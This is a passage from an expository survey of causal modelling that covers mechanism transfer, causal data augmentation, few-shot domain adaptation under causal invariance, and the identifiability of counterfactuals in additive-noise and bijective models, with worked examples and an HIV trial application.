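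Mechanism transfer beat training on the target data alone in 12 of the 18 countries. If both methods were equally likely to win in each country, 12 or more wins would happen by chance about 12% of the time, but the largest improvements were much bigger than the largest losses. Teshima and colleagues suggest that Φ may differ in Ireland and Italy, and that countries such as Japan and the Netherlands are easy enough for simpler methods. They offered these explanations after seeing the results. The experiment treats the years as independent draws, which is doubtful for economic data.

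Six cases are too few to test whether Φ is the same, so users have to rely on their knowledge of the field. Teshima and colleagues note that hospitals with different treatment policies, for example, would violate the assumption that Φ is the same. Their method also requires no hidden common causes.

### Later tests and alternatives

In 2021, Teshima and Sugiyama proposed a related method that generates new cases from a known causal graph. *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation* (2023) found that the method needs a minimum number of observations, which a small data set may not have. It also copies outliers into the artificial data and is sensitive to its settings. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (2026) tested the 2021 method on 100 measurements from the Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus whose construction determines the causal graph. Adding the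 artificial data made predictions worse. The 2026 paper instead proposes permuting the residuals of an additive noise model.

The method in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (2026) needs only one data set. It fits a predictor, changes selected inputs slightly and keeps each case's residual. In the reported experiments, this reduced test errors on small samples by at least 10%. In *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching*, Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026) fit a generator of outcomes to each source without requiring a shared mechanism. They then adjust a combination of the generators to match the few target cases. This improves predictions when the adjusted sources can come close to the target.

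Linear regression gives the clearest picture of how much a few target cases can help. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, start with K sets of inputs. For each set, the conditional distribution of the output given those inputs might be the same in the source and target data. For instance, a doctor may know the causes of skin cancer but not whether a certain symptom has the same relation to the disease in a new population. Kostin and colleagues train one model per set on the source data and use the target cases to choose among the models.

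With d inputs, training on target cases alone takes on the order of d/ε cases to get within ε of the best linear predictor. In favourable conditions, using the candidates reduces this to the order of d. Ignoring constants, that is 20 cases instead of 2000 for d = 20 and ε = 0.01. This requires a large source sample and one candidate that is better than the others by more than about log K/n, where n is the number of target cases. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better candidate. As a safeguard, the procedure discards any source model that differs too much from a model trained on the target cases, and uses the target-trained model if no source model is left.

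### Answers about individual cases

Recovering the noise also lets us answer questions about individual cases, which conditional distributions can't do. Suppose weather stations average 8 degrees at 500 metres and −2 degrees at 1500 metres. The causal conditional gives the range of temperatures to expect at 1500 metres. Now suppose one station at 500 metres measured 8.5 degrees, so its noise was 0.5 degrees. An additive noise model keeps that noise fixed when we change the altitude, so it implies that the same station would have measured −1.5 degrees at 1500 metres. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in the same case if the cause had been different.

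Knowing the causal direction and the joint distribution is not enough to identify the mechanism. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* gives an example with binary C and E. In one model, E equals C with probability 2/3 and differs from C otherwise. In another, E is always 0, always 1 or equal to C, with probability 1/3 each. Both models give the same joint distribution and the same results for every experiment that sets C. Suppose we observe C = 0 and E = 0. Under the first model, E would certainly have been 1 if C had been 1. Under the second, the probability is 1/2.

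*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies mechanisms in which the map from noise to effect is invertible for each fixed value of the cause. Additive noise, location-scale and post-nonlinear models are examples. Two such models give the same counterfactuals if and only if an invertible function that doesn't depend on the cause maps the noise of one model to the noise of the other.

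Suppose the noise is a single number independent of the cause, and the effect increases with the noise at every value of the cause. Then the data determine all counterfactuals, because each case keeps its percentile when the cause changes. For example, a station warmer than 90% of those at its altitude would also be warmer than 90% of those at any other altitude if it were moved there. The additive noise model is one model that meets these conditions.

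The data can't show that the effect increases with the noise. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) illustrates this with two models in which the cause C is 0 or 1 and the noise N is uniform between 0 and 1. In both models, the effect E equals N when C = 1. When C = 0, the first model has E = N − 1 and the second has E = −N. Only the first is an additive noise model, yet both give the same joint distribution of C and E. For a case with C = 0 and E = −0.2, the first model predicts that E would have been 0.8 under C = 1, and the second predicts 0.2. So even a perfect fit doesn't confirm what an additive noise model implies about individuals.

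A second data set with the same mechanism can show which model is correct. Suppose the first model is true and the new noise is always close to 0.8. Effects are then near 0.8 when C = 1 and near −0.2 when C = 0. The second model would require noise near 0.8 in one group and near 0.2 in the other. Its noise would then depend on the cause, so we can reject the second model.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove results for cases with hidden common causes. One result uses an instrumental variable that is independent of the noise, and another uses an observed variable that, when held fixed, makes the cause and the noise independent. If the noise has d dimensions, this observed variable needs at least d + 1 values with sufficiently different noise distributions.

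They tested these ideas on simulated video streaming, where the chosen video quality affects the connection speed and network capacity acts as the noise. Speed always increases with capacity here, so the assumption that the effect increases with the noise is easy to justify. Their counterfactual predictions had 4.1% of the squared error of a standard simulator that ignores the effect of quality on speed when quality was chosen at random, 10.0% with an instrument, and 10.4% with an observed common cause.

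Such an assumption is harder to find when the noise has several dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman point out that rotating two independent standard Gaussian noises doesn't change their distribution. A model that rotates them for only some values of the cause therefore fits the data as well as one that never rotates them, but gives different counterfactuals. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) studies conditions for whole causal models, and *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what extra invariance is needed when effects don't always increase with the noise.

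Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, test a proposed model using groups that must share the mechanism but have different noise distributions. A model is consistent with the data if and only if the noise it recovers is independent of the treatment within each group, much as conditional ANM requires independence within each data set.

Braun and colleagues applied this test to an HIV trial that compared one drug, given to 532 patients, with a combination of two, given to 522. The outcome was a pair of blood cell counts after 20 weeks, and they used the same counts before treatment to divide patients into nine groups. Three standard models passed, with p-values between 0.85 and 0.92. A mirrored version of one model, which fits the overall results of both treatments equally well, failed with p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Rotations of the noise by 30 degrees or more also failed, but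 rotations of up to 10 degrees passed. The trial can therefore rule out badly wrong counterfactuals but can't distinguish the three standard models, whose predictions mostly agree closely. They compared only averages, so a test of the full distributions might distinguish more. The test also assumes that the earlier counts affect the later ones only through the patient's underlying condition. If that is false, the test may reject a correct model or pass a wrong one.
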